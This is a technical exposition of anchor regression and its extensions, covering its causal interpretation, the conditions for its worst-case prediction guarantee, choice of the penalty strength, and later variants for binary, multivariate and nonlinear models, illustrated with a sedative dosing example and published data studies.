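A causal parameter describes what would happen to $Y$ if someone changed $X$. A doctor deciding whether to lower a dose needs this number, which is 1 in both sedative examples. A hospital forecasting how long its ventilators will be in use only observes the doses. They also carry information about severity, so a good forecast gives them more weight than their effect alone would justify. The extra weight depends on how far the relation between dose and severity might change, which $\gamma$ represents. With $\gamma=5$ the coefficient is 1.29 in the first example and 2.71 in the second, so the second is a very poor estimate of the drug's effect.

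The two aims coincide only when the anchors are valid instruments, there are enough of them, and $\gamma$ is infinite. *Causality and Generalizability* (2021) notes more generally that when interventions are bounded, the minimax linear predictor need not be the causal one. A large $\gamma$ is therefore not evidence that the coefficients are causal. If the instruments are invalid, the estimates do not converge to the causal coefficients as $\gamma \to \infty$, as the hidden-confounder example shows. Even if the instruments are valid, the estimates do not reach the causal coefficients at finite $\gamma$.

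A simulation in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) shows how far anchor regression can remain from the causal coefficients. The outcome depends on $X_1$ with coefficient 2, and $X_2$ is an effect of the outcome, so the causal coefficients are 2 and 0. An anchor with the values $-1$, 0 and 1 acts on $X_2$ with strength 0.3. Over 100 repetitions, anchor regression and DRIG had substantially larger coefficient errors than the paper's new estimators, which stayed close to the causal values. The anchor explains only the term $-0.3\,b_2A$ in the prediction error. This term has mean square $0.06\,b_2^2$, so even a penalty strength of 5 pushes $b_2$ only weakly toward zero. The method fails here at causal estimation, but this is consistent with its prediction guarantee, which covers only small shifts in $X_2$ when $X_2$ hardly shifts in the training data. An analyst who expects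 $X_2$ to become unreliable for other reasons should not rely on such a weak anchor.

A guarantee of this type doesn't need a causal model, provided that the analyst is willing to describe future distributions through second moments. In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) take two environments and assume only that the variables have finite second moments, with no structural equations or linear mechanisms. They average the two environments' second-moment matrices and add a multiple of a matrix built from their difference. The robustness set contains every distribution whose second-moment matrix is no larger than this sum in the sense of $\preceq$. The worst-case error over the set again equals an average training error plus a penalty. In anchor regression, the causal model gives the robustness set an interpretation, since it explains why hospitals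 that differed in a certain way might differ further in the same way.

Berarducci and colleagues need additional assumptions to interpret their limiting coefficients causally. The average outcome given its direct causes must be the same in both environments, as must the average product of each covariate and the causal model's error. For the limit to be unique, the environments must also differ enough in every direction of the covariates.

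Anchor regression itself supports a causal conclusion in one case. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call the coefficients anchor stable if they are the same for every $\gamma$. Comparing the two ends of the path is enough to check this, because a vector that minimises both the unexplained and the explained parts of the error also minimises every weighted sum of the two. If the causal graph has no cycles, some anchor acts directly on each covariate, some $b$ reduces the explained error to zero, and no effects cancel so exactly as to hide a dependence, then anchor-stable coefficients are the total causal effects of the covariates on $Y$, and no hidden variable confounds the relation. The analyst does not have to know beforehand whether $A$ is a valid instrument. The coefficients at the ends of the path are 2 and 1 in the first sedative example and 2 and 3 in the second, so neither example is anchor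 stable, as expected when unmeasured severity affects both the dose and the outcome.

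## When the anchor guarantee holds and how γ is chosen

The worst-case equality behind anchor regression is exact, but only within its model. The training and new data must come from linear equations with the same coefficients, and the covariates, the outcome and the hidden variables must not influence the anchor. The new shift must also lie in the robustness set, and the noise must have the same second moments as in training.

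The table uses the first sedative example, with $X=A+H+\varepsilon_X$ and $Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y$, to illustrate how each violation affects the mean squared error at a new hospital. It compares least squares (coefficient 1.67), anchor regression at $\gamma=5$ (1.29) and the causal parameter (1). All the conditions hold in the first row, and one fails in each of the others.

| New hospital | Least squares | $\gamma=5$ | Causal parameter |
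|---|---|---|---|
| Average dosing policy, nothing else changed | 3.22 | 4.02 | 5.00 |
| The drug's effect doubles | 6.56 | 8.88 | 11.00 |
| The drug has no effect | 3.89 | 3.16 | 3.00 |
| The variance of severity rises from 1 to 3 | 6.78 | 9.90 | 13.00 |
| Doses fall with severity, $v=-\sqrt5\,H$ | 9.42 | 6.62 | 5.00 |

### Changes to the equations

If the new hospital uses a stronger formulation of the drug, an entry of $\mathbf B$ changes. The penalty makes predictions worse if the drug's effect doubles, because it has moved the coefficient towards the old effect of 1, but it improves them if the drug has no effect. The theorem covers neither case, because $C^\gamma$ contains only amounts added to the equations, and raising $\gamma$ never makes it include changes to the equations themselves.

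Nonlinear relationships cause a similar problem. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, gives an example in which $Y=0.1X^3+\varepsilon_Y$ and the training shifts of $X$ range from 0 to 4. For any linear coefficient, the squared error under a shift $v$ eventually grows like $v^6$, but the anchor objective extrapolates it as $v^2$, so it greatly underestimates the worst-case error when $\gamma$ is large.

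Linearity in the anchor is a milder requirement when the anchor is a set of labels. If each hospital has its own indicator, for example, any pattern of differences in means is linear in $A$. The requirement is stricter for a calendar date entered as a single number, which can represent a steady drift but not a seasonal cycle. The equations may also contain feedback loops, and Rothenhäusler and colleagues then interpret the model as describing the system's equilibrium.

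### Anchors that the system influences

The proof assumes that shifts cause all of the error that $A$ explains. If the outcome influences the anchor, $A$ also explains some of the noise, so the penalty acts on differences that no shift caused.

Suppose that hospitals do not differ at all, so that $X=H+\varepsilon_X$ and $Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y$, and that the analyst uses as the anchor a discharge code that simply records $Y$. Least squares gives a coefficient of 2 and a mean squared error of 3. The anchor coefficient is

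$$b^\gamma=\frac{22\gamma}{3+8\gamma},$$

which is 2.56 at $\gamma=5$ and approaches 2.75. At $\gamma=5$ the error is 3.62, about 21% above least squares. The analyst gets nothing in return because there are no shifts to protect against.

Most real anchors are less extreme than this. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, diagnosis codes assigned at the end of a patient's stay still worked as anchors for several of the target databases. So violating the condition isn't always harmful, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a benefit.

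### Shifts beyond the robustness set

No value of $\gamma$ protects against shifts in directions absent from the training data. If the direction is present but the shift is larger than the guarantee covers, the damage is smaller, because the error grows smoothly past that limit. In the sedative example with $\gamma=5$, the guarantee ends at $|v|=\sqrt5$, where the error is 4.43. Each further unit of $v^2$ adds 0.08 to the error, compared with 0.44 for least squares.

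If the shift varies between patients, the set limits its mean square. When a hospital gives 10 extra units to one patient in twenty, chosen at random, the shift is still in $C^5$, since $10^2/20=5$. The guarantee then applies to the hospital's average error but not to each patient's error. For example, the mean squared error for the patients who receive the extra dose is 12.2.

### Unequal noise

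Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume that the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $A$, which gives every hospital the same noise distribution. This is unrealistic because some hospitals have far more varied patients than others. Londschien proves the same equality when $\varepsilon$ and $A$ are only uncorrelated. The proof barely changes, because zero correlation implies $P_A\varepsilon=0$, so the part of the error that $A$ explains is still $w^\top\mathbf MA$ and the rest is still $w^\top\varepsilon$. With hospital labels, the condition means that the noise has mean zero in each hospital. Any difference in means counts as a shift, and the noise variances can differ between hospitals.

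The guarantee then refers to noise averaged over the training hospitals. Suppose $\varepsilon_Y$ has variance 0 in half of the hospitals and 2 in the other half. The average variance is 1, so the worst case over $C^5$ is still 4.43. But a noisy hospital with a dose shift of $\sqrt5$ has an error of 5.43. As Londschien points out, a robustness set can contain a training environment's shift even when the guarantee doesn't bound the error in that environment.

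The noise at a new hospital may also differ from the training average. If only the variance of $\varepsilon_Y$ rises, the error rises equally for every coefficient, and the anchor solution is still the best choice for the same set of shifts. A change in the variance of $H$ is more serious. When severity varies more between patients, the dose becomes a better signal of severity, so discounting that signal adds more error. In the table, tripling the variance of $H$ raises the gap between least squares and anchor regression from 0.80 to 3.12.

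### Shifts chosen after seeing the patient

The proof also drops the cross term $2\,\mathbb E[(w^\top\varepsilon)(w^\top v)]$, which is zero only if the shift is uncorrelated with the noise. This condition holds when an opponent who knows the model's coefficients picks the worst single dosing policy for a whole hospital. The guarantee covers that opponent because the theorem takes the worst shift separately for each $b$.

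The guarantee can fail if the opponent sees each patient before choosing the shift. In the last row of the table, the opponent knows every patient's severity and sets $v=-\sqrt5\,H$, so that sicker patients receive less of the drug. The mean square of this shift is 5, which is within the limit for $\gamma=5$, but anchor regression has an error of 6.62, above the guaranteed 4.43.

If the opponent knows all of the noise terms, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a worst case of

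$$\Big(\sqrt{\mathbb E[(w^\top\varepsilon)^2]}+\sqrt{\gamma\,w^\top Sw}\Big)^2,$$

where $S=\mathbf M\,\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[AA^\top]\,\mathbf M^\top$ as before. The anchor objective adds the squares of these two terms, whereas here the terms add before squaring. In the sedative example, the causal parameter minimises the new expression for every $\gamma\ge0.8$. Someone facing this opponent should therefore use the causal parameter even if the shifts are small, and anchor regression is the wrong tool.

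A hospital can also make $v$ depend on $H$ without malice, by adopting a new protocol for dosing by severity. Setting $v=cH$ is equivalent to changing the coefficient of $H$ in the equation for the dose, so it is another change in $\mathbf B$.

### Choosing γ from a quantile

Analysts rarely know how large the shift will be, so they need another way to choose $\gamma$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues offer a second interpretation of $\gamma$ that assumes $X$, $Y$ and $A$ are jointly normal with mean zero, but needs no structural equations.

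The mean squared error among cases that share one value of the anchor, $\mathbb E[(Y-X^\top b)^2\mid A]$, varies with $A$. Let $Q(\alpha)$ be its $\alpha$-quantile. For every $b$, $Q(\alpha)$ equals the anchor objective when $\gamma$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. This is because the mean squared error given $A$ is the square of the error's conditional mean plus a variance that is the same for every $A$. The conditional mean is normal, so its square is its variance times a chi-squared variable. Taking the $\alpha$-quantile of the sum gives the anchor objective.

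| Quantile of the error given $A$ | Penalty strength |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 |
| 68% | 1 (least squares) |
| 90% | 2.71 |
| 95% | 3.84 |
| 99% | 6.63 |

Setting $\gamma=3.84$ thus minimises the level that the error stays below for 95% of anchor values.

Hospital labels are not normal variables, so Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove a second version of the guarantee for them. It assumes that each hospital's means of $X$ and $Y$ are a random draw from one normal distribution, that the spread around those means is the same at every hospital, and that the new hospital is another draw. $Q(\alpha)$ is then a quantile of the error at the new hospital, and the objective weights all training hospitals equally.

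Choosing $\gamma$ from the chi-squared table relies on normality. In the sedative example, $A$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the mean squared error given $A$ is the same for both values. All its quantiles are therefore equal, and least squares minimises every one of them. Rothenhäusler and colleagues advise against using the table to choose $\gamma$ in practice.

### Cross-validation by whole anchor levels

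The recommended way to choose $\gamma$ is cross-validation. The analyst picks a quantile, such as 90%, and repeatedly splits the data so that each anchor level (each hospital or each day) falls entirely in the training part or the test part. For each candidate $\gamma$, the analyst fits the coefficients on the training part, computes the average squared error within each held-out level, and takes the chosen quantile of those averages. The analyst then averages these quantiles over the splits and keeps the $\gamma$ with the lowest result.

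Holding out whole levels is essential. If patients from the same hospital appeared in both the training and test sets, the test data would follow the training distribution, and least squares would have the lowest average error however much hospitals differ. Using a quantile of the error also matters, because average error barely reflects protection against unusual hospitals.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate the procedure with 17,379 hourly counts of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. from 2011 and 2012. The model predicts the square root of the count from temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, after removing the effects of weekdays and holidays. The anchor is the date, with one level per day. They divided the two years into five consecutive blocks, trained on four and tested on the fifth.

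As $\gamma$ increased, the error on the worst days fell and the error on the best days rose slightly, as the theory predicts. A $\gamma$ of about 2 gave the lowest 90% quantile of the daily error, about 10% below that of least squares. The theory, which assumes normality, gives a fairly close value of 2.71. For the 5% quantile, the best $\gamma$ was about 0.35, while the theory gives 0.004.

The 10% gain is probably somewhat higher than an analyst would get in practice, because it comes from the $\gamma$ that did best on the test blocks, and an analyst has to choose $\gamma$ before seeing the new data. Still, a very simple change to least squares gave a useful gain on bad days in data with naturally occurring shifts.

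Cross-validation of this kind assumes that the next hospital will differ from the training hospitals about as much as they differ from one another. In the intensive-care study, leaving out one database at a time typically selected a $\gamma$ between 1 and 4. These values suited databases similar to those in training but were too small for the most dissimilar ones, such as a children's intensive-care unit. Choosing $\gamma$ by the worst database instead of the average does not easily solve the problem, since some databases have large errors only because their outcomes are noisy.

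Prior knowledge about the size of the shift is not a complete substitute either. When the intensive-care researchers made the ordinary lasso or ridge penalty ten times stronger, the best $\gamma$ fell by a factor of about ten, and they know of no explanation. If the best $\gamma$ depends on an unrelated tuning parameter, an analyst who correctly guesses that shifts will double still cannot be sure that $\gamma=4$ is right.

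The selected $\gamma$ may also be small because the data contain too little information. Berarducci and colleagues use cross-validation to choose the penalty in their related method. They note that when two environments are similar, sampling noise makes the most robust coefficients unreliable, and cross-validation may select an intermediate penalty. Environments that differ clearly allow a larger one. Their scale starts at 0 for least squares, so their values are not comparable with those of anchor regression. Similar training hospitals can therefore lead to a small $\gamma$ even if future shifts will be large.

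### Estimation from limited data

So far we have assumed that the expectations are known exactly. As the number of patients grows, the estimated coefficients converge to $b^\gamma$, at a speed that depends on how the patients are spread over hospitals.

For the lasso version of anchor regression, Rothenhäusler and colleagues bound the excess worst-case error, meaning the amount by which the estimate's worst case exceeds the best achievable one. With $d$ covariates, $m$ anchor levels, $s$ non-zero coefficients in $b^\gamma$ and $n_{\min}$ cases in the smallest level, the excess is of order

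$$\frac{s\,(\log d+\log m)}{n_{\min}}.$$

The corresponding bound for the ordinary lasso is $s\log d/n$, where $n$ is the total number of cases. The result assumes normal noise, covariates that are not too collinear, and equal weight for each level.

The smallest hospital matters because its mean error enters the penalty with full weight, however few patients it has. Ten hospitals with 1,000 patients each give $n_{\min}=1{,}000$. If nine have 1,100 and one has 100, the total is unchanged, but $n_{\min}$ falls to 100 and the upper bound is ten times larger. The actual loss may be smaller than the bound. The analyst can give small hospitals less weight, but that changes the shape of the robustness set and reduces protection against shifts that only the small hospitals show.

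Small groups also weaken the penalty itself. Let $\mu_e(b)$ be the true mean error in environment $e$, $\sigma_e^2(b)$ the variance of the errors around it and $n_e$ the number of cases. Londschien notes that the squared sample mean is too large on average:

$$\mathbb E[\hat\mu_e(b)^2]=\mu_e(b)^2+\frac{\sigma_e^2(b)}{n_e}.$$

The penalty therefore partly punishes ordinary noise, which no shift produced. The sample variance is too small by the same amount, $\sigma_e^2(b)/n_e$. If all environments have $n_e$ cases, collecting the terms shows that the estimator behaves on average as if the penalty strength were

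$$\gamma_{\text{effective}}=\frac{\gamma\,n_e}{n_e+\gamma-1}.$$

With 20 patients per hospital, $\gamma=5$ has an effective value of 4.2 and $\gamma=100$ has an effective value of 16.8. The effective value never exceeds $n_e$, the number of patients per hospital. The bias shrinks only with more patients per hospital, not with more hospitals of the same size. In the bike data, a day has at most 24 observations, so the ceiling is roughly 24, though hours of the same day are hardly independent. At the selected $\gamma$ of about 2, the bias is negligible.

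Londschien suggests subtracting an estimate of the bias, $\hat\sigma_e^2(b)/(n_e-1)$, from each squared mean. The objective is then no longer convex, so an algorithm may stop at a suboptimal solution.

### Coefficients that a second study would reproduce

A second research group with different hospitals may estimate different coefficients even if both groups have unlimited data. In the sedative example, the least-squares slope is 1.67 when the dosing policies are $\pm1$ but 1.33 when they are $\pm2$. The two ends of the anchor path do not depend on this spread. In both cases, partialling out gives 2 and the limit of infinite $\gamma$ gives 1.

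Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the infinite-$\gamma$ coefficients replicate under fairly general conditions. The two datasets must share $\mathbf B$ and $\mathbf M$, and their noise covariances must be proportional. The anchors may follow entirely different distributions. The theorem also needs what they call the projectability condition,

$$\operatorname{rank}\big(\operatorname{Cov}(A,X)\big)=\operatorname{rank}\big(\operatorname{Cov}(A,X)\,\big|\,\operatorname{Cov}(A,Y)\big),$$

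where the matrix on the right has $\operatorname{Cov}(A,Y)$ as an extra column. The condition says that the equations $\operatorname{Cov}(A,X)\,b=\operatorname{Cov}(A,Y)$ have a solution, or equivalently that some $b$ leaves no error for the anchors to explain. If so, the prediction error of the infinite-$\gamma$ coefficients has the same distribution under every shift in the span of $\mathbf M$. Otherwise every coefficient vector has an unbounded worst case as $\gamma$ grows.

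Analysts can check projectability in their data, but passing the check is often uninformative. Ten hospitals give nine equations, and with 48 covariates those equations almost always have a solution, even if the hospitals affect $Y$ directly. The check is more informative when there are more hospitals than covariates, because a solution then exists only if the differences in $Y$ between hospitals are a linear function of the differences in $X$, as they are when the instruments are valid.

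Coefficients can be replicable without being causal, like the limit of 3 in the second sedative example. Anchor stability (the same coefficients at every $\gamma$) is stronger evidence that they are causal. Together with projectability, it implies that least squares on any data shifted within the span of $\mathbf M$ gives the same coefficients with the same error.

The case of one covariate shows why stability can also support a causal interpretation. The slope within hospitals is biased if a hidden confounder affects both $X$ and $Y$, and the slope between hospitals is biased if the hospital affects $Y$ other than through $X$. If the two slopes agree, either both biases are absent or they happen to be equal.

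Because of the second possibility, the causal theorem has to assume that no effects cancel exactly. Suppose the hospital also affects the outcome directly, so that $Y=X+A+2H+\varepsilon_Y$ with the dose as before. The slope is 2 both within and between hospitals, so the coefficient is anchor stable, but the causal parameter is 1. With normal noise, these data have the same distribution as data from an unconfounded system in which the drug's effect is 2, so no test on $X$, $Y$ and $A$ could reveal the mistake. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but a finite sample can also mislead if the effects nearly cancel or if it is too small to detect that the slopes differ. Rothenhäusler and colleagues expect stability to be most useful for screening large numbers of possible effects, and this seems the right use for it.

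The second data study by Rothenhäusler and colleagues is a screening problem of this kind. The Genotype-Tissue Expression project measured the activity of 12,948 genes in samples from 714 deceased donors, and they used the 13 tissues with more than 300 samples. Within one tissue, they predicted a target gene's activity from that of all the other genes and ranked those genes by importance. They then counted how many of the top-ranked genes (20 or fewer) also ranked at the top in another tissue, and averaged the results over 200 randomly chosen targets.

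The anchors were sex, genotyping platform, summaries of genetic ancestry and estimated factors that stand in for hidden sources of variation. Tissue could not be an anchor because the data were already normalised within each tissue, which removes the differences in means between tissues. The researchers acknowledge that the estimated factors are not strictly external to the system, since they come partly from the gene measurements.

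The comparison method was a lasso after partialling out the anchors, which is anchor regression at $\gamma=0$. The anchor ranking scored each gene by its smallest absolute coefficient as $\gamma$ ranged from 0 to 1, so a gene ranked highly only if its coefficient stayed away from zero throughout that range. The anchor ranking replicated better across tissues than the lasso ranking, and replication was highest when it was used for both tissues.

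Prediction across tissues was poor. A lasso explained 37% of the variance on average in new samples from the same tissue, but in another tissue the average $R^2$ was slightly negative, which is worse than always predicting the mean. The study therefore supports anchor regression for finding associations that recur, but provides little evidence about its worst-case prediction error. Rankings at $\gamma=8$ and $\gamma=16$ also replicated well, but Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that whether such coefficients are scientifically meaningful depends on whether the anchors act as instruments or as confounders.

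## Extensions to other outcomes, unmeasured anchors and nonlinear models

The original anchor regression predicts one numerical outcome with a linear model and requires a measured anchor. Later work relaxes each of these requirements. The penalized loss still equals the worst-case loss over a set of shifts if the prediction error is linear in the shift and the loss is squared error. Otherwise, the penalty may still help, but this equality no longer holds.

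### Binary, ordered and censored outcomes

Squared error suits the number of days a patient spends on a ventilator. It is a poor match for whether the patient survives, or for a grade on a pain scale. It also mishandles censored outcomes, where the analyst knows only that a value lies beyond some limit, such as a stay that outlasted the records. For these outcomes Kook, Sick and Bühlmann (2021), in *Distributional Anchor Regression*, predict the whole distribution of $Y$ with a model of the form

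$$P(Y\le y\mid X=x)=F\big(h(y)-x^\top b\big),$$

where $F$ is a fixed curve, such as the logistic, and the data determine the increasing function $h$. The coefficients minimise

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i+\frac{\xi}{n}\,\|\Pi_{\mathbf A}\,r\|^2 .$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the log-likelihood of case $i$, $\xi\ge0$ is the penalty strength, and $r$ is a vector of score residuals, which replace the least-squares residuals. Subtracting a constant $\alpha$ inside $F$ moves the predicted distribution upward, and a case's score residual is the derivative of $\ell_i$ with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha=0$. The residual is positive if the outcome was higher than the model predicted. In a normal linear model, it is the ordinary residual divided by its standard deviation, and the objective is equivalent to anchor regression with $\xi=(\gamma-1)/2$.

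For a binary outcome with a logistic $F$, let $p$ be the predicted probability that $Y=1$ and $\eta=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ the log-odds. Subtracting $\alpha$ inside $F$ raises the log-odds to $\eta+\alpha$, so

$$\ell(\alpha)=y(\eta+\alpha)-\log\big(1+e^{\eta+\alpha}\big),\qquad \ell'(0)=y-\frac{e^\eta}{1+e^\eta}=y-p .$$

The score residual is the outcome minus its predicted probability. With hospital labels as anchors, the penalty squares the gap between each hospital's observed rate and its average predicted rate. If a model predicts 20% mortality at a hospital where 30% of patients die, each patient at that hospital adds $0.01\xi$ to the sum of squares in the penalty.

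The exact guarantee does not carry over. Kook and colleagues prove a weaker result for the limit of large $\xi$, where the anchors and the score residuals are uncorrelated. If the average residual given $A$ is linear in $A$, it stays the same under every intervention on $A$. The result does not cover the spread of the residuals or finite $\xi$.

The linearity condition can also fail at new hospitals, even though it holds automatically across the training hospitals when the anchors are hospital labels. Suppose the dose equals the hospital's policy, $X=A=\pm1$, severity $H$ is $+2$ or $-2$ with equal probability, and the log-odds of a long stay are $X+H$. A logistic model with coefficient 0.45 then matches the rate of long stays at both training hospitals, 61% and 39%. At a new hospital with a policy of 3, it predicts 79%, but the true rate is 86%. The causal parameter is 1 and $A$ is a valid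 instrument, so the example also shows that uncorrelated residuals don't identify the causal parameter once the outcome is binary. Kook and colleagues found a similar bias in simulations with skewed and ordered outcomes.

Their data example uses house prices in 506 census tracts around Boston, with the town as the anchor. They left out one town at a time and predicted its prices from the rest. A mild penalty ($\xi$ of 1 or 10) improved predictions for the hardest areas, Beacon Hill, Back Bay and North End, and worsened them for most other towns, as the theory would suggest. But the records cap prices at \$50,000, and all three Beacon Hill tracts are at the cap. A model that treated these prices as censored seemed to predict the hard areas better even without the penalty, and the penalty then helped slightly less. Some of the worst-case error that the penalty had reduced therefore probably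 came from a wrong outcome model rather than a shift.

Kook and colleagues also warn that a very large shift in a bounded outcome can push almost every patient into the same category. The problem is most severe when there are only two categories.

### Anchors that nobody measured

The data may not record the relevant anchor $A$. For example, smoking habits or socioeconomic status can differ between regions and affect both current and later health, but the data may contain only a rough indicator of them. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021) analyses the use of a noisy proxy $W=\beta A+\varepsilon_W$ in place of $A$, where the noise $\varepsilon_W$ is independent of everything else.

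Take a single anchor with variance 1, and let $c$ be its coefficient in the prediction error $R=Y-X^\top b$. The anchor explains a mean square of $c^2$. The proxy explains only

$$\frac{\mathbb E[WR]^2}{\mathbb E[W^2]}=\frac{\beta^2c^2}{\beta^2+\mathbb E[\varepsilon_W^2]}=\rho\,c^2,$$

where $\rho$, the reliability of the proxy, lies between 0 and 1. A nominal penalty strength $\gamma$ therefore acts like $1+\rho(\gamma-1)$. The equality between objective and worst case is still exact, but for a smaller robustness set than the analyst intended. In the first sedative example, an analyst who sets $\gamma=5$ gets the following results.

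| Reliability | Effective penalty strength | Coefficient | Worst case the analyst computes | True worst case for $v^2\le5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.29 | 4.43 | 4.43 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1.33 | 4.33 | 4.44 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.40 | 4.20 | 4.52 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1.50 | 4.00 | 4.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.67 | 3.67 | 5.44 |

Protection falls only modestly until the proxy is quite bad. The fourth column is misleading because the computed worst case improves as the proxy gets worse.

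An analyst who knew $\rho$ could compensate by raising $\gamma$, but Oberst and colleagues show that data on $X$, $Y$ and $W$ do not generally determine $\rho$. With several anchors, even knowing the reliability may not be enough, because noise also changes the shape of the set. Suppose the records measure dosing policy exactly but case mix with reliability 0.25. At $\gamma=5$, the set covers squared shifts up to five times the training average in policy but only twice the average in case mix. Raising $\gamma$ to 17 increases the limit for case mix to five times the average, but it also increases the limit for policy to 17 times, which makes the model more conservative than intended.

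The difficulty arises only for bounded shifts. Under mild conditions, a coefficient vector's residuals are uncorrelated with $W$ exactly when they are uncorrelated with $A$. $W$ can therefore still serve as an instrument despite its noise, and the noise has no effect in the limit of infinite $\gamma$.

A second proxy $Z$, with its own independent noise, restores the original guarantee. The new penalty term uses the product of the two covariances:

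$$\frac{\mathbb E[WR]\;\mathbb E[ZR]}{\mathbb E[ZW]}=\frac{\beta_Wc\cdot\beta_Zc}{\beta_W\beta_Z}=c^2 .$$

The noise drops out because it entered only through $\mathbb E[W^2]$, which no longer appears. Oberst and colleagues prove the equality over the full set $C^\gamma$ for any number of anchors, provided that each proxy has as many dimensions as $A$ and responds to every direction in which $A$ varies. Two proxies for income, for example, do not meet this condition if the anchor also includes smoking. The noises in the two proxies must also be independent. If two databases copy the same wrong entry, the shared error inflates $\mathbb E[ZW]$ and the penalty is again too small.

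### Shifts known in advance

Anchor regression centres its robustness set on the training average, which wastes information if the analyst knows where the anchor is going. Someone forecasting winter pollution from data on the other seasons knows that winter will be colder. Oberst and colleagues' targeted version takes as inputs the expected mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the anchor in the new data. With an intercept $b_0$ and a single anchor whose training variance is $\sigma_A^2$, it minimises

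$$\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[R^2]+c^2(\sigma^2-\sigma_A^2)+(c\mu-b_0)^2 .$$

This equals the mean squared error in the new data, so the guarantee is exact if $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are right. The same coefficients also minimise the worst-case error over all anchor values whose mean squared distance from $\mu$ is at most $\sigma^2$.

In the sedative example the solution is

$$b=1+\frac{2}{2+\sigma^2},\qquad b_0=(1-b)\mu .$$

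The intercept accounts for the expected change in dosing policy, and the slope protects only against the uncertainty around that change. If the new hospital's policy is certain to be 2, the targeted model has a coefficient of 2, an intercept of $-2$ and an error of 3.00, compared with 4.35 for ordinary anchor regression at $\gamma=5$ and 5.00 for least squares. But if the forecast is wrong and the new hospital follows the average policy of the training hospitals, the targeted model has an error of 7.00, compared with 3.22 for least squares.

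Oberst and colleagues tried these methods on hourly measurements of fine-particle pollution in five Chinese cities. They used temperature as the anchor and predicted pollution from other weather variables in a season left out of training, which gave 20 tests. Cross-validation over the remaining seasons picked $\gamma=1$, which is least squares, in 11 tests and the largest candidate value, $\gamma=41$, in the other nine. Three seasons probably contain too little information to choose an intermediate value.

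In those nine tests, the mean squared error averaged 0.537 for least squares, 0.531 for anchor regression and 0.525 for the targeted version, which used the mean and variance of temperature in the test season. The gains over least squares are only about 1% and 2%, but the targeted version beat least squares in eight tests and lost by 0.001 in the other. A simpler method, which included temperature in the regression and plugged in its average for the test season, did worse than least squares, with an error of 0.569. This method ignores the variation in temperature around that average.

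The experiment provides little evidence about the value of a second proxy. The noisy copies of temperature had a reliability of 0.9, at which the formula above predicts that the noise does almost no harm. Untargeted anchor regression scored 0.531 whether it used the true temperature, one noisy copy or two.

### Several outcomes at once

Many problems have a vector of outcomes, such as the temperature at every point on a map. Durand, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution robustness for multivariate analysis via causal regularisation*, ask which multivariate methods can take an anchor penalty. Let $\Sigma$ be the matrix of second moments of $X$ and $Y$ together in the training data, and $\Sigma_A$ the same matrix for the parts of $X$ and $Y$ that the anchors explain. They call a loss anchor-compatible if its expectation is a linear function $f(\Sigma)$, and they replace the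 usual objective with

$$f(\Sigma)+(\gamma-1)f(\Sigma_A).$$

Reduced-rank regression fits this scheme. It predicts $Y$ by $\mathbf WX$, where the matrix $\mathbf W$ has limited rank, so all the predictions depend on a few combinations of the covariates. Its loss is the squared error summed over outcomes. The worst-case equality holds for every $\mathbf W$, including those of limited rank. With a single outcome, a fixed shift can be the worst case, but a fixed shift is usually not the worst for several outcomes at once, so only a shift that varies between cases attains the bound.

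Durand and colleagues also count partial least squares as compatible. This method finds the combinations of $X$ and of $Y$ with the largest covariance, and its loss, the negative of that covariance, is linear in $\Sigma$. Linearity isn't sufficient, though, because the proof also assumes that the largest allowed shift is the worst one, which is true if $f$ is never negative on a second-moment matrix. The negative covariance, unlike squared error, doesn't meet this condition.

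The sedative example is a counterexample. If the dose shift varies around zero with mean square $s$, the covariance of dose and ventilator time is $4+s$. Larger shifts raise the covariance and lower the loss, so the worst case over $s\le\gamma$ is $s=0$, where the loss is $-4$. The formula gives $-(4+\gamma)$, which is the loss in the best case. Partial least squares with an anchor penalty may still predict well, but the theorem can't explain why.

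The main application uses reduced-rank regression with a ridge penalty to recover the temperature response to external influences, such as greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions, from simulated yearly temperature maps. The anchor is the climate's natural variation over decades. Durand and colleagues trained on four simulators in which this variation is weak and tested on three in which it is strong. The average $R^2$ on the test simulators was 0.506 without the anchor penalty, 0.537 at $\gamma=5$ and 0.533 at $\gamma=100$. On the training simulators, it fell from 0.510 without the penalty to 0.500 at $\gamma=5$ and 0.487 at $\gamma=100$. The result matches the theory well, in a setting close to ideal for the method because the shift strengthens a kind of variation already present in training.

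The second study predicts ten air-quality measurements from three weather variables, training on two seasons, tuning on a third and testing on the fourth, in all 24 arrangements. Partial least squares with the anchor penalty had a mean squared error of 0.723 and beat ordinary linear regression (0.821) in 22 arrangements. The study did not test partial least squares without the penalty, so the improvement may not come from the penalty. Among methods tested both ways, results were mixed. The penalty lowered the error of linear regression from 0.821 to 0.780 but raised that of ridge regression from 0.770 to 0.781. Invariant risk minimisation, a 2019 method that seeks one predictor that is optimal in every environment, had the lowest error both on average (0.685) and in the worst arrangement.

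### Nonlinear models

The natural way to make anchor regression nonlinear is to replace $X^\top b$ with a flexible function $f(X)$:

$$\mathbb E_{\text{train}}\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big]+(\gamma-1)\,\mathbb E_{\text{train}}\big[\big(P_A(Y-f(X))\big)^2\big].$$

*Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* minimises this objective with boosted decision trees, a method known as anchor boosting. The objective is quick to fit, but the equality that justifies it for linear models no longer holds. In the proof, the prediction error is $w^\top(\varepsilon+v)$, with the same $w$ for every shift. When $f$ is nonlinear, the effect of a shift depends on the patient's covariates before the shift, so the error that $A$ explains in training no longer determines the error under a larger shift.

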